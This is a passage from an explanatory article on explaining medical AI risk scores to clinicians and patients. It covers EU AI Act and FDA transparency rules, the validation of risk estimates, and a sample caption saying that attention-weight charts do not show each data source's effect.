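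The reader experiments suggest that trust in a model should rest on validation. They provide little evidence that a busy clinician will catch the model's errors from a heatmap. Developers are better placed to do this, because they can examine hundreds of explanations before release, look for repeated artefacts and rerun the model without them. They still need faithful explanations, and doctors still have a duty to tell patients why they recommend a treatment.

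### What do regulators require?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. Developers must make such a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use that output properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations. The Act also requires human oversight and, as Baskerville and colleagues note, lets users disregard, override or reverse the output. It doesn't prescribe heatmaps, attention weights or any other method of explanation.

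The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for these duties for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028, so hospitals should check which date applies.

Article 86 of the Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. It covers listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A cancer patient therefore probably has no right under this article to an explanation of her risk score, although her doctor still has to explain the treatment decision.

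According to the University of Michigan, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. Nonbinding principles that the FDA published with Canadian and British regulators in 2024 define transparency more broadly, to include a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when available. A developer could follow much of this guidance by stating clearly which patients the model works for, and a chart of attention weights would not make up for omitting that information.

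ArteraAI Prostate, which the FDA authorised in 2025, mainly estimates a patient's long-term risk, such as the chance that prostate cancer will spread within ten years. It uses AI to analyse biopsy images, and the company's commercial test combines them with clinical data. Researchers can check the estimate against patient outcomes. Among men with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should develop metastases within that period. No such check exists for a statement that the image received 66.5% of the attention. Authorisation of a risk estimate also wouldn't validate a modality chart shown beside it.

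### A note to accompany the chart

If a developer does display modality weights, they should include a short note. The version below is for the kidney patient and assumes that all her data are real measurements and that nobody has compared this model's weights with measured effects. If the developer has made that comparison, they should replace the sentence about it with the result. The chart should show any missing modality as missing.

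> **How to read this chart.** This patient's risk score is well above the average for the patients used to develop the model. At one step of its calculation, the model gave 66.5% of the attention weight to the tissue image, 24.5% to the pathology report and 9% to gene expression. These percentages do not show how much each source changed the score, or whether it raised or lowered it. The source with the smallest weight may have had the largest effect. We have not tested whether the weights match measured effects in this model. The chart also does not show that the prediction is correct, what caused the disease or which treatment would help. The validation summary gives the model's accuracy in patients with this cancer. The image and the report describe the same tumour, so they are not independent evidence. The clinician should check that all three sources belong to this patient and that the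 report contains no errors. If the score could affect a decision, the clinician should ask the laboratory to rerun the model with each source replaced by an average patient's data, and to report how far the score moves and in which direction.
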